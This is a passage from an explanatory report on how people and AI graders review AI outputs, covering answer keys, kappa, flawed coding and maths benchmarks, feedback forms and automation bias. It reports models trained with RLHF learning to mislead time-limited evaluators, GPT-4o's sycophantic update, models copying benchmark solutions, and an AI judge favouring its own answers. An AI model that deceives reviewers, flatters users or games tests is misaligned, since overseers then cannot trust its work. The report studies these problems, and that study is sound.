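The agency should therefore include many more wrong recommendations than occur in normal work, and score the catch rate and the false override rate separately. If 25 recommendations are wrong and 25 are right, a caseworker who approves everything scores only 50%. Even with 25 errors, a caseworker who catches 15 could have a true catch rate between about 41% and 77%. A test of this size can screen out careless candidates, but it can't give a precise error rate for the referral formula.

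A scored test also depends on its answer key. A candidate who notices a fault missing from the key will lose marks for being right. The agency therefore needs good people to write the key, but at that stage it has little besides credentials and past work to judge them by. GDPval's organisers relied on past work. They read the tasks themselves, promoted people who consistently wrote good ones to reviewer, and later put the best reviewers in charge of finding and mentoring others.

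### Agreement beyond chance

When no answer key exists yet, test designers fall back on inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent reviewers reach the same judgement on the same case. The raw percentage can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 outputs and agree on 90 of them. If each had chosen which 90 to pass at random, they would still have agreed on about 82.

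| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement of 90% sounds excellent, but two reviewers who passed 90% of outputs at random would agree on 82%: both would pass 81% and both would fail 1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

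$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The value is so low here because, as the table shows, each reviewer failed 10 outputs but only 5 of them were the same, so the two lists of faulty outputs are rather different. If each reviewer had passed 50 outputs and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.80.

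Medical AI tests often use another measure, macro-F1, for the same reason. It scores agreement on passes and fails separately, then averages the two scores. The score for fails is twice the number of shared fails divided by both reviewers' total fails, or 10 / 20 = 0.50. The same calculation for passes gives 170 / 180 = 0.94, so the average is 0.72. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test that uses macro-F1, explains that when most criteria fall on one side, plain accuracy mainly reflects that side.

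Neither measure shows who is right. Two reviewers who apply the same mistaken guideline will have a kappa of 1. Kappa also changes with the mix of cases, so comparing its values across tests is risky.

### What a majority vote adds

If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in another 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for a single reviewer.

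Real reviewers share training, guidelines and habits, so they will all misjudge some of the same cases. In the table below, each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, but there are some cases that every reviewer gets wrong. Their remaining mistakes are independent.

| Share of cases that fool every reviewer | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
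| 10% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 15% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

If all reviewers miss the same 10% of cases, adding more reviewers cannot raise accuracy above 90%. If they all miss the same 15%, going from three reviewers to five adds less than one percentage point, and the money would be better spent on someone with different training. Majority voting can lower accuracy on very hard cases. If each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

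### How often experts agree

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that 262 physicians who practised across 60 countries helped build it. It has 5,000 conversations, each with a physician-written list of criteria for a good reply. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria in all. An AI grader checks whether a reply meets them, which replaces one vague judgement about quality with many small ones.

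Physicians still disagree about small, individual items. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, two physicians judged the same 911 items and agreed on 75.6%, with a kappa of 0.51. Their total scores for each case differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is full marks. A difference of a few hundredths between two models on a single case therefore means very little, though these differences partly average out over thousands of cases.

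OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in 2026, based on clinicians' conversations with models. At least three physicians adjudicated each example over three phases of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). For comparison, Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) had specialty-matched physicians answer every task, with web access and unlimited time. A version of GPT-5.4 built into OpenAI's product for clinicians scored higher than the physicians.

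A panel of physicians working over several rounds can collect more points than one doctor will think to include in a single reply, which may be why physicians lost on a test that physicians adjudicated. The result probably reflects completeness more than clinical judgement. OpenAI also built both the test and the winning product.

GDPval's graders had a harder job, because they compared whole pieces of work, such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo. Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the AI's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's work as 0. They measure agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 70.8%, which is much weaker than it looks, because graders who picked a winner by tossing a coin would reach 50%.

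Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since experts in the same job value style and layout differently, but it still affects what counts as an AI failure. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human, they preferred the AI's work in about 23% of the new ratings. Roughly 3% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

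In GDPval, experts also took 109 minutes on average to judge a piece of AI work, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. From these times, Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long the work would take if experts tried the AI once and redid the task whenever the result fell short. With GPT-4o, whose work beat the human's on 12.5% of tasks, this would take longer than never using the AI. With GPT-5, which did so on 39%, it would be about 1.12 times as fast as working without the AI. A simple review of a benefit claim may take five minutes, but for open-ended professional work, review takes up a large part of the total time.

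### How closely automated graders match experts

Experts take over an hour per comparison and can't grade every new model, so OpenAI trained an AI grader for GDPval. The grader agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

That gap probably understates the difference in quality, because the experts also make mistakes. Suppose each comparison has one right answer, there are no ties, and all mistakes are independent. If two equally accurate experts agree 70.8% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time, and a grader who agrees with them 65.7% of the time is right only about 74% of the time. These assumptions are crude, but the calculation shows that a perfect grader would agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other.

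The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1, the grader for HealthBench, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *JHealthBench-L* reports a less favourable result for its English-language graders. On 52 cases shared with HealthBench, they reached a macro-F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, compared with 0.728 among the physicians themselves. The two results don't contradict each other, because the second comes from different graders and a small set of cases, but each new grader needs its own check.

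The standard for accepting an AI grader can be too easy to meet. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* accepted its grader if the grader's macro-F1 was at least at the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. A smaller validation set widens that interval, which makes the second condition easier to meet.

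AI graders can also favour output from related models. GDPval's grader, which is built on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts when it judged output from capable OpenAI models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses GDPval's tasks with AI judges, reports that pairs of judges from three developers gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. The human figure is a little lower, but the two studies measure agreement differently, and the AI judges may agree because they miss the same errors.

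Simple grading programs fail in other ways. A physics question in a test called PHYBench asks for the tension in a rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, which equals the reference answer of $\sqrt{6}P/18$, but the grading program gave it zero.

### Faults that expert review missed

In 2024, developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three developers reviewing each one. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the problems and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

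OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 were seriously flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem involved changing a diagram tool, and its tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

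The first reviewers had been asked to find these same faults, so a gap in their instructions can't be the main explanation. They may have done well. The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 published problems, or about one in six, were flawed. If every problem that OpenAI discarded in 2024 was truly flawed, which is unlikely under such a strict rule, the first review caught about 93% of the flawed problems it saw. Many flawed problems still remained because most of the original problems were flawed. Test designers who start with mostly flawed problems need either a near-perfect catch rate or a second round of review.

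The auditors also had better evidence. To notice that a test is too narrow, a reviewer has to imagine a valid fix that the original programmer didn't write, which is hard from the description and tests alone. By 2026, strong models had attempted each problem many times, so the auditors could look at fixes that seemed right but failed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the total). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers had to form their own judgement before seeing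 the automated analysis (independent first judgement). An outside auditor who went through the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24% in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, but did not count tasks that are too easy to pass.

Too-easy tasks matter here because the best models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10% of all tasks were broken ones that a model with that score passed. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix gets through. In other cases, the model may not have solved the task at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

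Mathematics has clearer right answers than software, but its tests have not been much more reliable. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI put the share with errors at 42% in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). It corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

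A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer has to spend that time to solve the problem independently, and one who reads the author's solution instead may repeat the author's mistake. Once the test is in use, a wrong reference answer is hard to spot because a problem that every model fails just looks very difficult. Not all the faults were subtle. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the problem's author confirms that the statement of the first public example contained a meaningless formula, which apparently no one had reported until a reader pointed it out.

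Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised every model's score but left the ranking mostly unchanged. A faulty test can therefore still be useful for choosing between two models, but it is much less useful for estimating a model's error rate, which the referral formula requires.

### Auditing only the failures

Most of these audits started from cases where a model's answer differed from the reference answer. The share of those differences that come from faults in the test varies widely.

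| Test | What auditors examined | Share with faults in the test or its grading |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that o3 often failed | At least 59% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 tasks that a filter flagged | 87% (engineers' count) |
| Three physics tests | 152 cases marked as model errors | 97% |
| *IslamicTurathBench* | 462 questions flagged after a trial run | 24% |

The last row comes from *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship whose designers ran models on it before release and sent the suspicious questions back to their experts. The experts corrected 112 and left 350 unchanged. Changing all of these answers to match the models would have spoiled about three good questions for every one it fixed, so a model's disagreement is a good reason to recheck an answer but weak grounds for changing it.

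The physics figures come from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which matched each problem to a physicist in its subfield. For four of the six tests, the physicists examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. This saves a great deal of expert time but can inflate the corrected score. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The whole rise came from removing questions, since the number of questions fell from 202 to 116 and the model's average number of right answers fell from about 96 to 91. A test in condensed-matter theory gives stronger evidence, because the physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions, 29 of them after repairs, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

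An audit that rechecks only apparent failures can't find the cases where the AI and the reference answer are wrong in the same way. Statisticians call this partial verification, because the true answer is known only for some cases, usually those that someone picked for review. Suppose an agency's AI matches the reference answer on 920 of 1,000 claims. Caseworkers recheck the other 80 and find that the AI was right on 30 of them, so its score rises from 92% to 95%. If 2% of the 920 matching answers are wrong, its true accuracy is only about 93.2%. The agency can estimate the error rate among the matches by rechecking a random sample of them.

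Reference answers for rule-based decisions, such as those a benefits agency makes, can also be wrong many at once. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a tax test whose reference answers came from a program that left out an instruction to stop one line of the calculation from going below zero. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of 300 answers. The paper also found two reference amounts that contradicted each other in a test on how much property a debtor can protect from creditors. It didn't settle which was legally correct, and doing so would take a lawyer.

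### Work without a reference answer

Nobody can write an answer key in advance for open-ended work such as research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for the best-informed reviewers they could find. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

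The reviewers rejected both papers. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They thought the experiments were poorly motivated, the conclusions went beyond the evidence, and the writing was very hard to follow. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the reviewers found a few minor results interesting. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

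The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been biased against other approaches. They were also co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limits in exchange for depth, because blind conference review also has serious problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about one paper in four, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. With agreement this low, a single acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality. Two confident rejections by people who had spent months on the question are better evidence, but two papers are too few to show how often AI research fails.

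The agents also had AI tools review their drafts, and the tools raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The tools listed fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight, mostly adding caveats instead of changing the research. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the reviewer can judge research, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

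## Studies of how reviewers' corrections are given and used

The researchers who rejected two AI-written papers gave scores, confidence ratings and detailed criticisms. A caseworker who disagrees with a benefits AI may only click "reject". Developers can learn far more from feedback like the researchers', but it takes far longer to give.

### Seven forms of feedback

Suppose the AI drafts a refusal letter with two faults. It counts all the money in a joint account as the claimant's, and it gives the wrong deadline for an appeal. A reviewer could respond in any of these ways:

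| Form | Example | Cost to the reviewer | What the developer learns | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail | Reading the letter | The letter isn't fit to send | Which fault, and how bad |
| Score | 2 out of 5 | Reading and choosing a number | Roughly how bad it is | Which fault, and what this reviewer means by a 2 |
| Ranking of two outputs | Letter B beats letter A | Reading two letters | Which version to prefer | Whether either is fit to send |
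| Rubric item | "Gives the right deadline": no | One judgement per item, after someone has written the items | Which requirement failed | Any fault that no item covers |
| Edited output | A corrected letter | Rewriting | One acceptable answer | Which changes mattered and which were taste |
| Error label with severity | Savings: major. Deadline: major. | Finding and classifying each fault, after training | Which faults occur, how often and how serious they are | How to put them right |
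| Written reason | "Half this money is her sister's" | Composing an explanation | The cause, including causes nobody expected | Easy counting |

Translators use error labels in a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). A reviewer marks each error in the text, names its type and rates its severity, and a program turns the labels into a score. If a minor error counts for 1 point and a major one for 5, a letter with five clumsy phrases gets the same score as a letter with one wrong deadline. Only the labels let the developer tell the two letters apart.

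An agency can also combine forms of feedback. If reviewers pass or fail every letter and add labels and a reason only when they fail one, they do the time-consuming work on only a small share of the letters.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how well a single score reflects different kinds of error. One group of crowd workers rated 900 texts, mostly written by AI, from 1 to 5, and another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a developer who looked only at the scores could easily miss them.

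Error labels also have problems. Hosking and colleagues told models to write either assertively or cautiously, then compared crowd workers' labels with their own careful checks of a sample. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. The models are long out of date, but the finding concerns how people judge text.

Written reasons can be unreliable too, even though reviewers have to think to write them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 crowd workers choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The workers noticed the swap only 9% of the time. One worker had chosen a reply that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other reply as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

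The page didn't show the two replies side by side, and the workers had no stake in the texts. A caseworker who has just read a claimant's file would probably notice if "grant" turned into "refuse". Still, a reviewer's plausible reasons for a choice are weak evidence that the software stored the right one. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings for training AI. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release, and fixing it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

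### Experts, lay raters and AI judges

Feedback from the public is much cheaper than feedback from experts. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared the two kinds of feedback on emotional support from language models, using three qualities called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The figures below are on the same scale as kappa.

| Agreement between | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
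| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Average lay rating and average expert rating | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

A single lay rating is very unreliable here, but the average is more reliable because individual differences partly cancel out. Even the experts agreed poorly on Endorse, so one expert's opinion would be an unreliable reference answer. The expert figures also come from only 60 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for Endorse runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

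Averaging can't remove a mistake that most raters share. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy, perhaps because they gave speakers credit for good intentions. This suggests that claimants can judge whether a benefits agency's refusal letter is clear and polite, but that someone who knows the rules has to judge whether the refusal is right.

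AI judges varied in how closely they agreed with experts. In *What Users Cannot See*, two AI judges' agreement with the experts' average was 0.63 to 0.72. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges compared the same pairs of answers as clinical specialists. They generally agreed with the specialists on the best tool but ranked the others differently. On a scale where 1 is the same order and −1 is the reverse, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.27, and GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, averaged −0.20.

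### When models train on approval

Biased ratings matter more when developers use them for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings, then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people rate errors more highly when they sound confident, the first model may learn to make its errors sound confident.

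Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 45 human evaluators. They trained models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program. After training, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, although the models were hardly more accurate. Their catch rate fell in all three set-ups:

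| Task | Source of the reward | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's judgements of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Questions | General preferences from a public chat site | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 70% | 52% |

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that bugs may explain much of that paper's result. According to their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the software for the question task cut each passage to 482 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), although the average passage has about 5,000. The reward model received none of the passage. As a result, the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could teach the model little except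 how to guess persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups, and the model's accuracy then rose along with its reward. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step, which complicates the comparison. When they cut the passages again, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

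Wen and colleagues reply that a reward model without the passage is realistic, because people with limited time can't check long articles either. This is a weak defence of the claim that standard training misleads people, but it describes a lot of real review quite well. The experiment is reasonable evidence for a narrower claim, that a model can learn to persuade reviewers who can't check its source. An agency would create the same conditions if it trained its AI on the approval of caseworkers who saw the AI's reasons but not the claimant's file.

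*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in other tests. After RLHF, more than 80% of replies got the top rating, well above the share before. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common on the Marketplace benchmark: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT whose training included a new reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model began to flatter people and encourage their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt before release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a small trial liked it. The clicks may be only part of the cause, because OpenAI had made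 several changes at once and suspects that they acted together.

### A record of one override

A thumbs-down doesn't explain what went wrong. An agency can ask its caseworkers for more, as in this invented record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Claim 4817 |
| Why someone reviewed it | AI's estimated error probability of 7% was above the 6% threshold |
| AI output and version | Refuse: savings of 18,400 exceed the limit of 16,000. Version 3.2 |
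| Reviewer | Caseworker 12 |
| First judgement, before seeing the AI's | Grant |
| Final judgement | Grant (override) |
| Reason code | No rule covers this situation |
| Evidence | Bank statement names the claimant and her sister; sister's letter confirms equal shares |
| Later outcome | A second caseworker upheld the grant after three months |

In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says it expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend that hospitals record the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then look for changes from right to wrong as well as useful corrections. This requires records of accepted cases too, because a log of overrides would not show it if caseworker 12 had written "grant", seen the AI's "refuse" and changed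 the decision to match.

The reason code lets the agency count similar cases, and the evidence lets someone else check this one. Without the version number, staff might blame the current model for a fault that developers have already fixed. Until someone fills in the later outcome, an override shows only that the reviewer disagreed with the AI, and the agency can't calculate override precision.

### What a correction can change

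The override changes the decision on claim 4817 immediately, but any wider change should wait until someone else has confirmed the correction. In the earlier example of an AI that was 90% accurate, 45 of the reviewer's 105 overrides were wrong, so an agency that copied them all into its training data would be training the AI on those mistakes.

A confirmed correction may show that a reference answer is wrong. If a test case has a similar joint account and its reference answer is "refuse", the agency should correct it and rescore earlier results. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling people's attributes from what they say, used such a process. Annotators labelled the remarks before seeing a model's labels, and an expert then settled disagreements to produce the reference labels. The model was sometimes right, as when the annotators missed that "This doesn't look vegetarian!", said in Italian,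 suggests a vegetarian speaker.

The reason code on claim 4817 indicates a gap in the requirements, since nobody has decided how to split joint accounts. Policy staff need to write the rule, and testers need to add cases for it. Retraining would be the wrong fix. OpenAI made a similar change after the GPT-4o update. It had no release tests for sycophancy, so it started adding them, and it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

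When the rule is clear but the AI keeps getting it wrong, confirmed corrections can go into the training data, but mistakes among them are hard to notice afterwards. Wu trained reward models on pairs of replies after swapping some of the "better" and "worse" labels. With 10% of the labels swapped at random, accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 30% of the labels did much more damage when the swaps were in close pairs than when they were in clear ones. This is a problem for override data, because a referral threshold sends mostly close cases to reviewers. The ICO expects organisations to have controls that keep reviewers' errors out of the AI system, and a way to recheck the decisions of one "rogue" reviewer. Such a recheck is only possible if the record identifies the reviewer.

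Corrections can also change who decides later claims. If later outcomes show that reviewers err more often than assumed, the agency should raise the referral threshold. But if records show that the AI is wrong on 15% of joint-account claims while estimating its error probability at 3%, a general threshold low enough to catch those claims would also send caseworkers too many ordinary ones. It would be better to refer all joint-account claims until developers fix the estimates.

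### Keeping corrected cases out of the test

Once a corrected case is in the training data, it is no longer a fair test, because the AI may have memorised the answer. Suppose the AI gets 900 of 1,000 test claims right. The agency trains it on 50 of the 100 failures and leaves them in the test. If the AI memorises those 50 answers and learns nothing else, its score rises from 90% to 95%, but it is no better on new claims.

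The agency therefore has to remove the 50 claims from the test, but that isn't enough. The AI would get 900 of the remaining 950 right, or 94.7%, because the agency has removed only failures. Adding 50 new claims at random barely helps, since the AI would get about 45 of them right and score 94.5%. The agency needs a completely new test set, or it should split its claims at random before anyone scores them, then take training corrections from one part and test on the other. If the test part reveals a fault, developers can look for similar claims elsewhere to train on.

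Related cases can also leak answers when they are divided between the training and test data. Li and Wang say developers should keep all images from one patient in the same set, and should set thresholds and calibrate the model without using test data. A benefits agency should likewise keep claims from one household together, and shouldn't use the claims in its final test to choose its referral threshold.

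The AI's answers can also get into the test through the reviewers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In its main part, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw suggestions from GPT-4 and others did not.

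Schroeder and colleagues then used each group's labels as reference answers to score GPT-4 by F1, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, but it scored 0.47 against the labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against the labels from people who had. People applied one theme, basing decisions on data, to 4 excerpts without the suggestions and 19 with them. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without the suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about the suggestions.

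Some of the higher score could be real, because people choosing from 20 themes overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. Schroeder and colleagues compared crowd workers with other crowd workers rather than with experts, so their experiment can't separate useful reminders from undue influence. Test designers can avoid most of the problem by having people write down their reference answers before seeing the AI's.

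### Errors outside the override log

Even careful records cover only the cases that someone reviewed. Li and Wang describe this problem, called partial verification, in medicine. Surgeons mostly remove thyroid nodules that look suspicious, so those are the nodules that get a firm diagnosis from tissue, and results from them may not hold for nodules in general. Appeals against benefit decisions are selective in a similar way, because people may appeal a wrong refusal but hardly ever appeal a wrong grant.

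Suppose an AI decides 1,000 claims. The agency refers 100 of them to caseworkers, who find and correct 20 errors. Auditors then check a random 90 of the other 900 claims and find 3 errors. Since they checked one claim in ten, there are probably about 30 errors among the 900, none of which appear in the override log. The caseworkers may also have missed errors in the 80 claims they accepted, so auditors recheck 40 of those and find another 3.

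| Claims | Number | Audit result | Estimated AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and overridden | 20 | All 20 overrides confirmed | 20 |
| Reviewed and accepted | 80 | 3 errors in 40 | 6 |
| Never reviewed | 900 | 3 errors in 90 | 30 |
| **All claims** | **1,000** | | **56** |

The caseworkers caught about 77% of the errors in the claims they reviewed (20 of 26), but only about 36% of all the AI's errors (20 of 56). An agency that used only its log would estimate the AI's error rate at 20% if it divided the caught errors by the number of reviewed claims, or 2% if it divided them by the number of all claims. Based on the audit, the rate is about 5.6%.

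Multiplying by ten is valid only because the agency drew the 90 claims at random. If auditors had picked claims that looked odd, nobody would know how many other claims each error represented. Li and Wang warn that this kind of weighting is credible only when its assumptions are credible. The auditors, too, should judge each claim before they see the AI's answer.

The 30 hidden errors don't prove that the agency should review more claims. At 500 each, they cost 15,000. Checking all 900 claims at 10 per review would cost 9,000, and caseworkers who err on 4% of them would make 36 mistakes, costing another 18,000. The review would save more than its total cost of 27,000 only if the 900 claims contained more than 54 errors.

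Three errors in 90 claims give only a very rough estimate, though. The 900 claims could plausibly contain anywhere from about 10 to 84 errors, a range that includes the break-even point of 54. If the agency repeats the audit every month and the rate holds, after five months it will have found 15 errors in 450 claims. The plausible range will then be about 18 to 49 errors per month, which is below the break-even point, so the agency can be fairly confident that reviewing everything would be a waste. It should still check which claims the errors came from. If most of the 15 involve seasonal workers, referring those claims may be worthwhile even though the average error rate is low.

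## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong AI decisions

An audit can estimate how many errors reviewers miss, but it can't show whether the AI's answer made them miss those errors. A caseworker who accepts an AI's wrong refusal of a claim might have refused it without the AI. To separate the AI's influence from reviewers' own errors, researchers run experiments in which they control the AI's advice.

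### How the experiments work

The researcher collects cases with settled reference answers and asks people who know the field to judge them with advice presented as coming from an AI. The researcher makes the advice wrong in some cases, and often no real AI produced it. If participants judge each case both without and with the advice, the researcher can count how often they correct a mistake and how often they abandon a right answer. Suppose that, over 1,000 judgements, participants correct 80 mistakes and abandon 30 right answers after seeing the advice. Accuracy rises by five percentage points, but that average doesn't show that the advice may have caused up to 30 new errors.

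In other experiments, people never answer unaided. These experiments compare cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, or compare two groups of people who got different advice.

Agreement with a wrong AI is weak evidence of automation bias, because people and AI systems often make the same mistake independently. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which resident doctors assessed breast images, and it counts every response that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias. Some of those residents might have given the same wrong answer without the AI's suggestion.

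Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often doctors agree with wrong AI suggestions in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen subset. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw it and 38.8% of the time if they didn't, so about two-thirds of the agreement would have happened without the AI.

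The remaining 17 percentage points may be automation bias, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. They included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately hard, the doctors without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

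### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

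| Radiologists | Graded correctly with right advice | Graded correctly with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who copied every AI suggestion would have been right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the averages in the table refer to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% and the very experienced ones on about 71%. In that case, the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying the AI, and the very experienced ones did only slightly better than it.

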